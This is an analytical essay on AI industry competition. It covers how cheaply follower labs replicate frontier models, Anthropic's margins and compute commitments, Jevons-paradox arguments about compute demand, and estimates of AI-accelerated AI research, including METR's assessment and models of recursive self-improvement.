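One of Epoch AI's examples comes from biology. Within seven months of the release of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, a small academic team had built a similar system called RoseTTAFold. The team knew the general outline of AlphaFold 2's design but not the exact architecture or training methods, which DeepMind published on the day RoseTTAFold appeared. Even so, RoseTTAFold scored 80.3% on a measure of how closely predicted shapes match real ones, compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2. Epoch AI roughly estimates that RoseTTAFold used about half as much compute.

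Reasoning models spread faster. OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024, and several companies had similar models within months. DeepSeek released R1 about four months later. According to hearsay cited by Epoch AI, Anthropic reproduced the method within two weeks of OpenAI's announcement, though getting a method to work in-house takes less time than releasing a finished model. OpenAI also probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, which would make its head start longer than the public dates suggest.

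### What DeepSeek's $6 million paid for

DeepSeek is the best-known example of a company following cheaply. Josephson reports that the final training run of DeepSeek-V3, the model on which R1 is based, took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, which Nvidia could sell to China until October 2023. DeepSeek put the cost at about $6 million, or a little over $2 per chip-hour.

The $6 million covers only V3's final training run, which was a very small part of what DeepSeek spent. *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a January 2025 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cites reports that the company had 50,000 chips of the same generation as those used for the run. He thought they had cost around $1 billion. If the reports are right, the whole fleet could have completed the run in about 56 hours, using less than 1% of the chip-hours it could supply in a year. Amodei says companies use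 the remaining chips to develop the ideas behind a model, and sometimes to train larger models that aren't ready or that need more than one attempt. The $6 million also leaves out salaries, data and the reinforcement learning that turned V3 into R1.

Even so, the final run was cheap, and people disagreed about what that meant. Amodei argued that it was about as cheap as anyone should have expected. He guessed that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold a year. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet 9 to 12 months before DeepSeek trained V3, so on that trend, matching Sonnet should have cost a third to a quarter as much. He also judged V3 to be worse than Sonnet, which he estimated should cut the cost roughly in half again. Together these factors predict that V3 would cost about an eighth as much as Sonnet.

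Amodei said only that Sonnet cost "a few $10M's". If it cost $30 million, V3 was five times cheaper, a smaller reduction than the trend predicts. If it cost $50 million, V3 was about eight times cheaper, which matches the trend. He called V3 "an expected point on an ongoing cost reduction curve", and said the surprise was that a Chinese company had reached it first. His argument is reasonably sound, but it depends on a private figure and his own guess about the trend. He also had an interest in the conclusion because he was defending export controls.

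He thought R1 was less of an achievement than V3. Every company was then spending very little on reinforcement learning for reasoning, so going from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains, and anyone with a strong base model could afford that. He expected this opportunity to disappear as spending rose. Epoch AI's estimates of 4 × 10²⁴ operations for R1 and, speculatively, 4 × 10²⁵ for o1 are consistent with his account. The o1 figure assumes that OpenAI built it on GPT-4o and that the later training added little. The tenfold difference therefore comes mostly from the base models, and little can be inferred from it about the cost of copying o1's reasoning.

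A reader of *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and export controls*, a LessWrong post about Amodei's essay, thought Amodei had passed over the most important result, R1-Zero. This version of R1 learned to reason through reinforcement learning without worked examples. The reader asked whether the big companies already knew this would work. If they didn't, DeepSeek gave its rivals a valuable method for free.

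*DeepSeek made it even harder for US AI companies*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, took a gloomier view of the same events. It described R1 as about 27 times cheaper than o1 and called the implications for the business of companies like OpenAI and Anthropic worrying. The factor of 27 matches the ratio of OpenAI's price for input tokens to DeepSeek's, so it can't be compared with Amodei's factor of eight for training. But Amodei's account is also discouraging for a leader, because if training costs fall fourfold every year, rivals will always be able to build last year's best model for a quarter of what it cost.

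### Why copying isn't enough

Followers such as MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs. They would need little research of their own if they could simply take over a leader's discoveries. Evidently, a company that knows a method works for a rival must still learn how to make it work on its own models, data and chips.

A follower that needed no experiments could put all its compute into one training run, but this would only partly make up for having less compute. If a leader used a fifth of its development compute for its final run, a follower with a tenth as much compute in total could manage a run half that size.

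Copying also takes time. Epoch AI points out that even if a company learned all of a new model's methods on release day, it would still have to train its own model, which might take three months, while the leader kept improving. Some measured lags are shorter. Kimi K3.1 Pro's was 64 days, so Moonshot can't have started a three-month run after the release of the model it matched. It must have been on course to reach that level anyway, or have improved an existing model with further training, which can be much quicker.

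Leaders also copy followers, which is easier when the followers publish their methods and weights. Amodei expected American companies to apply any of DeepSeek's efficiency gains that they hadn't already found to training runs costing billions of dollars. Researchers also move in both directions. Some have left OpenAI for the French developer Mistral, but many more leave universities for companies with far more compute. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Epoch AI estimates that the American salaries are about twice as high after adjusting for the cost of living.

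Epoch AI concludes that efficiency probably can't make up for a tenfold compute gap. Companies with more compute come up with new ideas at least as often as those with less, and spillovers help both. Distillation favours followers, but probably not by enough to offset the gap. Epoch AI says its evidence is limited and doesn't rule out an exception, especially after a breakthrough as large as reasoning models.

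This conclusion is about competing at the frontier. A follower content to arrive four or six months late has a much easier task, because the capability it wants to match gets cheaper to reach while it works. The leader's business depends on whether it can earn back the model's cost in those months.

### How long a model takes to pay for itself

The payback time is the cost of developing a model divided by its monthly gross profit, which is revenue minus the cost of serving customers. Anthropic's 2026 securities filing allows a rough calculation. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) gives revenue of $16.28 billion for the first half of the year, a cost of revenue of $2.4 billion and research and development spending of $9.7 billion. It describes the $9.7 billion as computing and infrastructure costs. But *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion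 in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives a lower figure for all the company's compute, so the $9.7 billion almost certainly includes salaries and other research costs.

These figures give a gross profit of $13.9 billion in six months, or $2.3 billion a month, and a gross margin of 85%. In *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, Palazzolo presents that margin as an answer to people who doubt the business. If six months of research produces one generation of models, that generation costs $9.7 billion, which the gross profit covers in 4.2 months.

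If a follower matches the models and forces Anthropic to halve its prices, and customers use the same amount, monthly gross profit falls to just under $1 billion. The payback time depends on how long Anthropic could charge full price before the cut.

| Months at full price | Months to repay $9.7 billion |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10.1 |
| 2 | 7.3 |
| 3 | 5.9 |
| 4 | 4.5 |
| 5 or more | 4.2 |

Armstrong (2026) reports in *Is Anthropic Worth $2 Trillion?* that models less than six months old brought in over 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter, so a generation has less than ten months to earn its money. If a model has about six months to earn back its cost, it must sell at full price for roughly three of them. Epoch AI's average lag of four months for open-weight models and the six to eight months in CAISI's tests both allow that much time, but Kimi K3.1 Pro's two-month lag does not.

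The payback time depends heavily on which costs are counted. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports an operating loss of $693 million for the first half, which implies about $4.9 billion of other costs, such as sales and administration. If the models have to cover those as well, the payback time rises to 6.5 months at full price and more than five years at half price. This probably overstates the payback time, because some of the other costs were stock-based pay, which uses no cash.

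Growth helps Anthropic recover its research costs faster. Revenue reached $16.96 billion in the third quarter. If recent models earned 80% of that at the same 85% margin, they recouped the cost of the first half's research in about two and a half months. The margin was probably lower, because Anthropic used $5 billion of expensive short-term compute that quarter. Counting all of that as a cost of serving customers, which is too pessimistic, gives about four months.

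OpenAI seems to have had less room to cut prices. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) estimates that GPT-5 had a gross margin of about 30%. According to Quantum Zeitgeist's *GPT-5 Margin*, the paper also concludes that the model's four months on the market were too short to recover its research costs. nl, a commenter on Hacker News, objects that OpenAI should spread some of those costs over the whole GPT-5 series, since later versions built on the same work. That would give OpenAI longer to recover them, but it wouldn't protect the margin. A company with an 85% margin can halve its prices and still make a profit on every answer, while one with a 30% margin would lose money on each.

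### The case that cheap followers erode margins

Critics of AI companies' valuations argue that models are becoming a commodity. They say buyers can swap one model for another, so competition pushes the price down to the cost of running the model, which is itself falling. A leader would then earn nothing above its running costs to recoup its research spending or build its next cluster.

The argument was weaker when R1 came out. Cloutier and colleagues say nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming and agentic tasks that Anthropic's revenue depends on. In August 2026, Fireworks, which runs open-weight models for customers, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day. That was twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March, though OpenAI's volume had probably grown by August.

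Customers can also leave easily. About 80% of Anthropic's first-half revenue came from businesses that pay by usage, and many can cut back or cancel with little or no notice. According to Kahn, the company had about $10.8 billion of future revenue under contract in June, less than two months' sales at the third-quarter rate.

Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company's revenue grew 47% in the third quarter after 144% in the second, and that its operating margin, adjusted for stock-based pay and charitable charges, fell from 19% to 15%. Lower prices on new models and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million. Nolan thinks cheaper competitors may be part of the reason.

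The accounts don't show that followers were the main pressure on Anthropic's margins. Without the price reductions, revenue would have been only about 3.5% higher. Anthropic attributes the operating loss primarily to $5 billion of short-term compute, which costs much more than capacity under long contracts, and to $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Anthropic wouldn't have rented extra chips at a premium if it had too few customers, so a shortage of compute probably hurt its margins more than followers did that quarter.

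The slowdown in sales has several possible causes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic's models fared poorly against their rivals for a time. Users disliked several versions of Opus, while OpenAI's Astra was impressive. OpenAI is also a leader with a lot of compute, so customers who moved there were not choosing a cheap follower. Armstrong mentions competition from open-weight models as well as from OpenAI.

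He also attributes some of the slowdown to customer bans, which had little to do with competition for customers. According to the filing, 5–7% of revenue came from customers who broke Anthropic's usage policy, mostly AI developers distilling Claude, and the company cut them off in August and September. Followers had been paying for part of the research they were copying. But the bans can't account for much of the slowdown. Even if they had removed 7% of revenue for the whole quarter, growth without the bans would have been about 58%, far below 144%.

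### The case that customers keep paying for the best

In *The moat is moot*, Nicolas (2026) agrees with critics that any given level of capability gets about ten times cheaper every year. He argues that this doesn't ruin the companies that make the models, since they earn money by staying ahead rather than by defending any one model. Armstrong compares them to film studios, whose success depends on their next release.

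Anthropic's revenue fits that description. Less than a fifth of its third-quarter revenue came from older models, and by the company's measure of revenue retention, the business customers it had a year earlier were spending about nine times as much. Chinese developers offer some of the cheapest capable models, but Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that the six leading Chinese AI companies earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI. Followers may process huge numbers of tokens, but they earn little revenue per token.

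Customers may be switching to the newest Claude to save money, however, rather than because they will pay a premium for the frontier. The filing says each release cuts the cost of completing a task by 25–45%. After Anthropic cut prices with Opus 4.5 in November 2025, its quarterly growth rose from 48% to 132%. Armstrong takes this as evidence that lower prices increase total revenue, but Opus 4.5 was also a better model, and the two effects are hard to separate.

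Both views probably describe part of the market. The leader's profit is temporary on work that a six-month-old model does well enough, but safer on long or difficult tasks, where a failed attempt can cost a customer more than the tokens do. Its margin depends on how quickly new work that needs the best model replaces older work that has become cheap. So far this has happened quickly enough, but the record of large sales covers less than two years.

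### Paying for the next cluster

A leader takes a risk by committing to chips years before it knows what its models will earn. Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases total about $895 billion. About $448 billion of that falls due before the end of 2030, according to *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026).

Spread evenly from October 2026, that is about $105 billion a year. By Epoch AI's figures, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter and earned about $1.70 in revenue for each dollar spent. To keep that ratio, it would need average revenue of about $180 billion a year, 2.6 times its third-quarter rate. If followers forced it to halve its prices, customers would have to buy more than five times as much as they did in that quarter. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, says the company could easily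 pay if exponential growth continues, but could struggle if demand for its products is nearing saturation.

A few bad quarters wouldn't stop Anthropic from building. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, enough to cover nearly 17 months of those commitments with no revenue. Investors have supplied most of that money, so a leader's ability to fund its next cluster depends on their expectations as well as its current margins. Low-cost followers could hurt a leader more by lowering those expectations than by taking its customers.

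A price war would hurt followers too. They earn far less than the leader and still have to pay for chips, experiments and staff, and Chinese developers can't easily buy the best chips even when they have the money. Epoch AI also cites the economist Kenneth Arrow's old argument that companies do less research when others can take the results for free. If copying became cheap enough to eliminate the leader's premium, the leader would have less reason to fund the next advance, and followers would have less to copy.

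## Whether cheaper AI raises the demand for large clusters

Followers with cheaper models can take a leader's customers and reduce its margin, but many people in the industry expect falling prices to eventually help the owners of large clusters. They argue that cheaper AI attracts so much new use that total demand for computing power rises, and that whoever already has the most computing power will gain the most. There is good evidence that demand rises, but it is much less clear that the extra demand protects any particular developer's lead.

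### The Jevons paradox

The idea that greater efficiency can increase total consumption comes from the history of coal use. James Watt's steam engine used less coal than Thomas Newcomen's earlier design to do the same work, yet England's coal consumption rose sharply after Watt introduced it, because cheaper steam power made engines worth buying in many more industries. In *The Coal Question* (1865), the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that Britain couldn't rely on better engines to save its coal. Economists call the rise in use that follows an efficiency gain the rebound effect. If the rebound is large enough to raise total consumption, they call it the Jevons paradox.

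In January 2025, share prices of American technology companies plunged on the news that DeepSeek had built a leading chatbot for a fraction of its rivals' costs (NPR, *Why the AI world is suddenly obsessed with a 160-year-old economics paradox*, 2025). If good models needed so few chips, the industry seemed to be buying far too many. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, replied in a post on 27 January that this was another case of the Jevons paradox. He predicted that use of AI would skyrocket, "turning it into a commodity we just can't get enough of" (reprinted in Fortune, 2025).

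Microsoft rents out computing power and sells other companies' models, so it benefits from higher total demand whichever developer is ahead. Higher demand alone is not enough for a developer whose business depends on having the best model.

### The arithmetic of a price cut

Whether total spending rises depends on how strongly buyers respond to a lower price. Economists measure this with the price elasticity of demand, e, which is roughly the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. If the price falls by a factor g and the elasticity stays constant, use rises by a factor of g^e. Spending is price times quantity, so it changes by a factor of

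g^e / g = g^(e − 1).

If the price of a given capability falls tenfold and the price elasticity of demand is 1.3, use rises 20-fold and spending doubles. At an elasticity of 0.7, spending halves because use rises only fivefold.

Demand for chips can hold up even when spending on AI falls, because only part of the fall in prices comes from using less computation. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of a given score on GPQA Diamond fell 5.3-fold a year, and that better algorithms accounted for a factor of 3.2. With an elasticity of 0.7, use would rise 3.2-fold in a year while the computation per answer fell 3.2-fold. Total computation would stay the same but customers would spend about 40% less, so a developer could have busy data centres and shrinking revenue. With an elasticity of 1.3, total computation would rise 2.7-fold and spending 1.6-fold.

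### Is AI more like energy or labour?

A 2025 essay by Epoch AI agrees with Nadella's conclusion but rejects his analogy. Most studies of modern energy markets find that the rebound in use from greater efficiency is too weak to raise total consumption. The rebound also varies a great deal between markets, so what happened with coal in the 1860s doesn't determine how buyers will respond to cheaper AI. More efficient use of water has often increased total use, while better fuel economy in cars has mostly just saved drivers money.

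Epoch AI proposes a different test, the elasticity of substitution between AI and everything else people buy, which measures how readily buyers replace other things with AI when AI gets cheaper. If it is above 1, a fall in AI's price raises AI's share of total spending, and if it is below 1, that share falls. While AI is a very small part of the economy, this elasticity is almost equal to e, so using it doesn't change the arithmetic, but it does focus the analysis on what AI would replace.

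The effect of cheaper computing on demand has changed over time. The inflation-adjusted cost of computation fell more than a trillionfold between 1945 and 2006. Spending on computers rose from a negligible share of US GDP in 1959 to about 1% in 2000, so demand must have been elastic in those decades. The share fell after the dot-com crash, and by 2025 spending on all computing hardware was about 0.6% of GDP. Epoch AI suggests that demand became saturated, much as a first mobile phone is very useful but hardly anyone needs a second.

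The elasticity need only have dropped slightly below 1 for this to happen. If the price of computing halved every two years after 2000, it fell almost 6,000-fold in 25 years. By the formula, an elasticity of about 0.94 would then be enough to reduce computing's share from 1% to 0.6%.

Epoch AI expects the market for AI to avoid saturation because AI can replace labour. American workers receive about 60% of GDP, a hundred times what the country spends on computing hardware. If AI could do all the work that people do, businesses would have reason to spend as much on compute as they now spend on wages. That is an extreme case, since it includes physical work. Epoch AI accepts that if AI stalled at the level of 2025's chatbots, the market would saturate and greater efficiency would then reduce spending on compute.

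The essay's evidence from AI itself is that spending on compute rose more than a thousandfold while algorithms were improving quickly. This disproves the claim that efficiency always reduces spending, but it doesn't show that efficiency caused the rise, because models were also learning to do things that no earlier model could do at any price.

### What has happened to demand since

By late 2026 there was no sign that efficiency had reduced the demand for chips. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated that November, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and the cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023.

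Computing power has grown 2.5-fold a year and performance per dollar 1.49-fold, so spending on AI chips has risen about 1.7-fold a year. If all of this growth in spending was a response to falling prices, a 5.3-fold annual fall in the price of a given capability would imply an elasticity of demand of about 1.3. The 13-fold fall that Roodman and Bye estimate would imply an elasticity of about 1.2.

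The response to price alone is probably weaker, because better models brought in customers who wouldn't have bought the old ones at any price. Chip sales also reflect what companies expect to sell, not only what customers are buying now. If those expectations prove too high, chip sales could fall even while AI use keeps rising.

Training compute has also grown twice as fast as the supply of new chips. At those rates, the largest training run's share of new computing capacity doubles every year, which can't continue for long. Either the growth of training compute slows to match the growth of chip supply, or a few developers take most of the supply.

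### Who benefits from the extra demand

Even if cheaper AI greatly increases the demand for compute, a leader's advantage depends on how much more it has than its followers.

A general boom in computing, which the Jevons argument predicts, helps the follower catch up sooner. In the catch-up formula, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute and threefold yearly efficiency gains is about 10 months behind when both companies' compute grows fivefold a year. If strong demand funds tenfold growth at both, the lag falls to 8 months. If both grow only 2.5-fold, the recent pace of chip sales, it rises to 14 months. To lengthen the lag, the leader has to get a larger share of new chips than it has now.

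Cheaper AI raises the demand for large clusters only if the efficiency gains work at the leader's scale. According to Epoch AI's essay, the main design changes in DeepSeek-V3 should improve even extremely large models, so they gave big developers a reason to train larger ones (the performance effect). Distillation mostly produces an access effect and gives the leader little reason to buy a larger cluster. Gains that appear only at large scale, such as those Gundlach and colleagues found, favour the leader most.

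For cheaper AI to raise demand for large clusters, customers also have to want more than a cheap version of last year's model, even though each year's newest model costs more to run than the last. In *Cut Off*, an essay on access to frontier AI, Leicht argues that they will, because companies compete with one another and defenders face attackers who may have the newest model.

The leader must also have compute that its rivals can't get. A rival with enough money can build a data centre that draws a gigawatt of power in about two years. Colossus 2, now the largest, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100 chips, but Meta's Hyperion site should reach 3.7 million by January 2028. Export controls are a more lasting obstacle for Chinese developers, who may get few extra chips from a worldwide boom in production.

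Owning the largest cluster has not been enough to produce the best model. Leicht reports that in 2026 Anthropic was so short of compute that it sought a deal to use a data centre owned by its rival xAI. Colossus 2 is a project of xAI, now called SpaceXAI, but Anthropic's models led the Progress Index in December. An owner whose chips would otherwise stand idle may earn more by renting them to a competitor than by training with them. If it rents them out, another company gets the lead in capability.

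A leader that already has its chips benefits more from a shortage than from a boom. Leicht calls access to frontier models a zero-sum game, because every new customer uses chips that could have served another. When demand exceeds supply, a developer with long-term contracts keeps its costs down while others pay more to expand, as Anthropic did in the third quarter of 2026. But some of the customers a leader can't serve will go to followers.

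### More chips, more AI researchers

A developer can use its chips to run models that do AI research as well as to serve customers. When a model takes less computation to run, the developer can run more copies on the same chips, and a developer with ten times its rival's inference compute can run ten times as many copies as its rival. If these models find better methods, the next models will need less computation to run or be better at research, and progress will speed up again. A lead of a few months might then grow. This argument is harder to answer than the one about demand because it doesn't depend on what customers do.

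Tadepalli built a model to find out when such a loop would sustain itself, with progress continuing to accelerate without any increase in chips or human staff. He calls this a software-driven intelligence explosion.

In his model, research consists of many tasks, only some of which AI can do. Capability is the share it can do, and efficiency is how much research each unit of inference compute produces on those tasks. The tasks complement one another, so a team that writes code extremely fast but chooses experiments slowly soon has to wait for the choices.

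Both capability and efficiency have to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI does its tasks faster and faster until the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. If only capability improves, AI can do more kinds of work, but a fixed number of chips has to cover all of them, and the workforce of AI researchers doesn't grow.

Ideas get harder to find, which works against both. Researchers can remove duplicated text from their training data or correct the balance between parameters and text only once, and later gains take more effort. The loop sustains itself only if each doubling of research effort more than doubles what AI can contribute to research.

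Tadepalli expresses the two conditions as ratios, each of which has to exceed 1:

Efficiency returns = growth in efficiency / growth in research effort = 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

Capability returns = (1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) / ((1 − 0.61) × 0.86) ≈ 3.5

The growth rates are logarithmic, so 0.92 means that efficiency grows 2.5-fold each year, and 0.86 means that the research staff grows 2.4-fold. In the second ratio, 1.93 is the yearly growth rate of the length of tasks that frontier models can complete, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023. He attributes 46% of that growth to better software and the rest to larger training runs. The 1.31 describes how research work is spread over short and long tasks. At that value, each doubling in task length automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. The 0.61 measures how easily one research task can substitute for another.

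At these values both conditions hold, but the efficiency condition is only just met. Each doubling of research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, and the loop requires at least 2 times. In the long run, with returns of 1.07, doubling the total amount of research ever done would raise the rate of progress by only 5%.

### Why the result is 49%

Every number in those ratios is uncertain, so Tadepalli drew 200,000 sets of values from ranges he chose to cover the published estimates. The efficiency condition held in 56% of the draws, the capability condition in 85%, and both in 49%. He warns that the 49% is a share of draws from those ranges, not the probability of an intelligence explosion.

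The result depends mainly on how fast efficiency improves. The loop never sustained itself in the fifth of draws with the slowest gains, but it did in 85% of the draws in the fastest fifth. Knowing the true rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

This rate of efficiency improvement is close to the one that determines how quickly followers catch up, and researchers disagree about it just as widely. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, Ho's central estimate for training, the efficiency returns would be 2.7 and the condition for a runaway would hold comfortably. But Tadepalli's calculation requires the gain in inference efficiency, which may be smaller. Faster efficiency gains would therefore let followers match old capability levels sooner, but would also make a leader's AI researchers more likely to produce a runaway.

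Other estimates of the returns to software research range from 0.83, derived from computer chess, to 1.89, derived from language models. So it's unclear from the published evidence whether the true value is above or below 1.

The model contains a single developer, so it can't show directly what would happen to a lead. But its two conditions don't depend on how much compute the developer has. If they hold for the leader, they also hold for a follower whose methods respond to research in the same way. A larger stock of chips lets the leader accelerate sooner and faster, but it doesn't prevent the follower from accelerating later.

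### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence that AI has started to speed up AI research comes from a single company, Anthropic. METR staff spent eleven weeks there between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

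The public part of METR's estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the company's scores on this index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before it, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration.

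The figure is uncertain. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models reduces the estimate to 1.4. METR says this lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models are. On Epoch AI's public index, the frontier has advanced at a steady 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024.

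Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, explains part of the discrepancy. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement.) Someone looking only at released models could reasonably see a single jump, at Mythos, and no other change of pace. Adding Anthropic's recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9. The public estimate also leaves out more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it.

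A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger boost to the researchers. Cotra (2026) works this out step by step in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and didn't see the redacted material.

Progress comes from better algorithms and more training compute. If compute doesn't grow any faster than it does now, algorithms have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace of progress. Cotra allows for a range of 2 to 3. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, algorithmic progress grows as the square root of labour, so speeding it up two to three times takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes even more labour. Cotra's rough guess is ten times as much. Anthropic's staff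 informally estimated that internal models made them about 12 times as productive.

### What a faster leader does to the lag

The table applies Gan's model to a case in which the leader starts six months ahead and doubles its pace for a year. The two followers are the same as before: a dependent one that starts out getting 80% of its progress from the leader, and an independent one that gets none. The gap in capability is in months of progress at the leader's old pace, while the lag is in calendar months.

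| After one year | Gap in capability | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Leader keeps its old pace, either follower | 6 | 6 months |
| Leader doubles its pace, dependent follower | 12 | 6 months |
| Leader doubles its pace, dependent follower, diffusion halved | 17.6 | 8.8 months |
| Leader doubles its pace, independent follower doesn't | 18 | 9 months |
| Leader and independent follower both double their pace | 6 | 3 months |

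If the leader starts moving twice as fast, a follower that learns mostly from the leader stays six months behind, because it also has more to learn from. But those six months now cover twice as much progress, and that larger gap matters in a military contest or when a capability is dangerous.

The lag grows only if the leader speeds up and keeps the benefits to itself. METR's doubling covers the year to October 2026, and followers' measured lags grew little over roughly the same period. If Anthropic's acceleration is real, its followers must have sped up too, by learning from the leaders or by using AI in their own research.

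Those lags compare released models, however, so they would miss a lead built on private ones.

### The experiment bottleneck

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas, and they can't speed up a training run by thinking faster. Tadepalli's October model leaves out experiment compute, as he acknowledges. He mentions an alternative calculation that counts this compute as part of research effort, which then grows at a rate of 1.15 instead of 0.86. That reduces the efficiency returns to 0.8, and the loop no longer sustains itself.

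The bottleneck is less serious if labour can replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu, whose results Tadepalli cites, estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58 when they counted all research compute, which would mean that extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips quite well. When they assumed that only experiments at the scale of frontier models count, the estimate was about zero, which would mean that extra researchers are no use without more chips.

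A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments. METR attributed 80% of Anthropic's acceleration to AI. Tadepalli accounted for the extra compute in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (November 2026) and estimated that AI's share was less than half.

One version of his calculation makes software progress proportional to labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45. Suppose software progress has become 2.5 times as fast. If experiment compute had not risen beyond its earlier trend, labour would have to be 5.3 times as productive. If it had risen threefold beyond that trend, labour would have to be only about 2.2 times as productive, and compute would account for slightly more than half of the speed-up. The threefold rise is only an example, and Anthropic's actual figures are private.

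The experiment bottleneck makes an explosive lead less likely, but it also makes a compute lead more valuable, so a steady advantage for the largest developer becomes more likely. If AI makes research labour abundant, experiments become the scarce input, and the developer with the most chips can run the most of them. On the same equation, a developer with ten times the experiment compute and equally good researchers makes 2.8 times the software progress, or ten times if labour can't replace experiments at all.

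According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

### Harder ideas, and ideas that spread

Diminishing returns slow a leader more than they slow its followers, because the leader has already used up the easier ideas. In Tadepalli's model, a less advanced follower makes more progress from the same amount of research, even if it learns nothing from the leader. The gap therefore narrows unless the leader has enough extra researchers to offset this advantage.

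The follower usually learns something, because methods that AI researchers discover can spread to rivals just as other methods do. Anthropic evidently takes this danger seriously. METR quotes the company as describing its redactions, which apparently covered evidence that it was pulling ahead, as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

Leaders also sell access to their frontier models, and anyone who can buy it can use the models for AI research, as Alibaba did with Claude. A leader that kept its best model private would lose sales and only delay its followers, who could start to automate their own research once their models reached the same level.

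Followers that match the leader's capability can't immediately run AI researchers on the same scale. Suppose a follower has a tenth of the leader's inference compute. If the follower's compute grows 2.5-fold a year, in line with chip sales, and efficiency improves at Tadepalli's rate of 2.5-fold a year, the follower needs another 15 months to run as many AI researchers as the leader could when it started. That is much longer than most measured lags.
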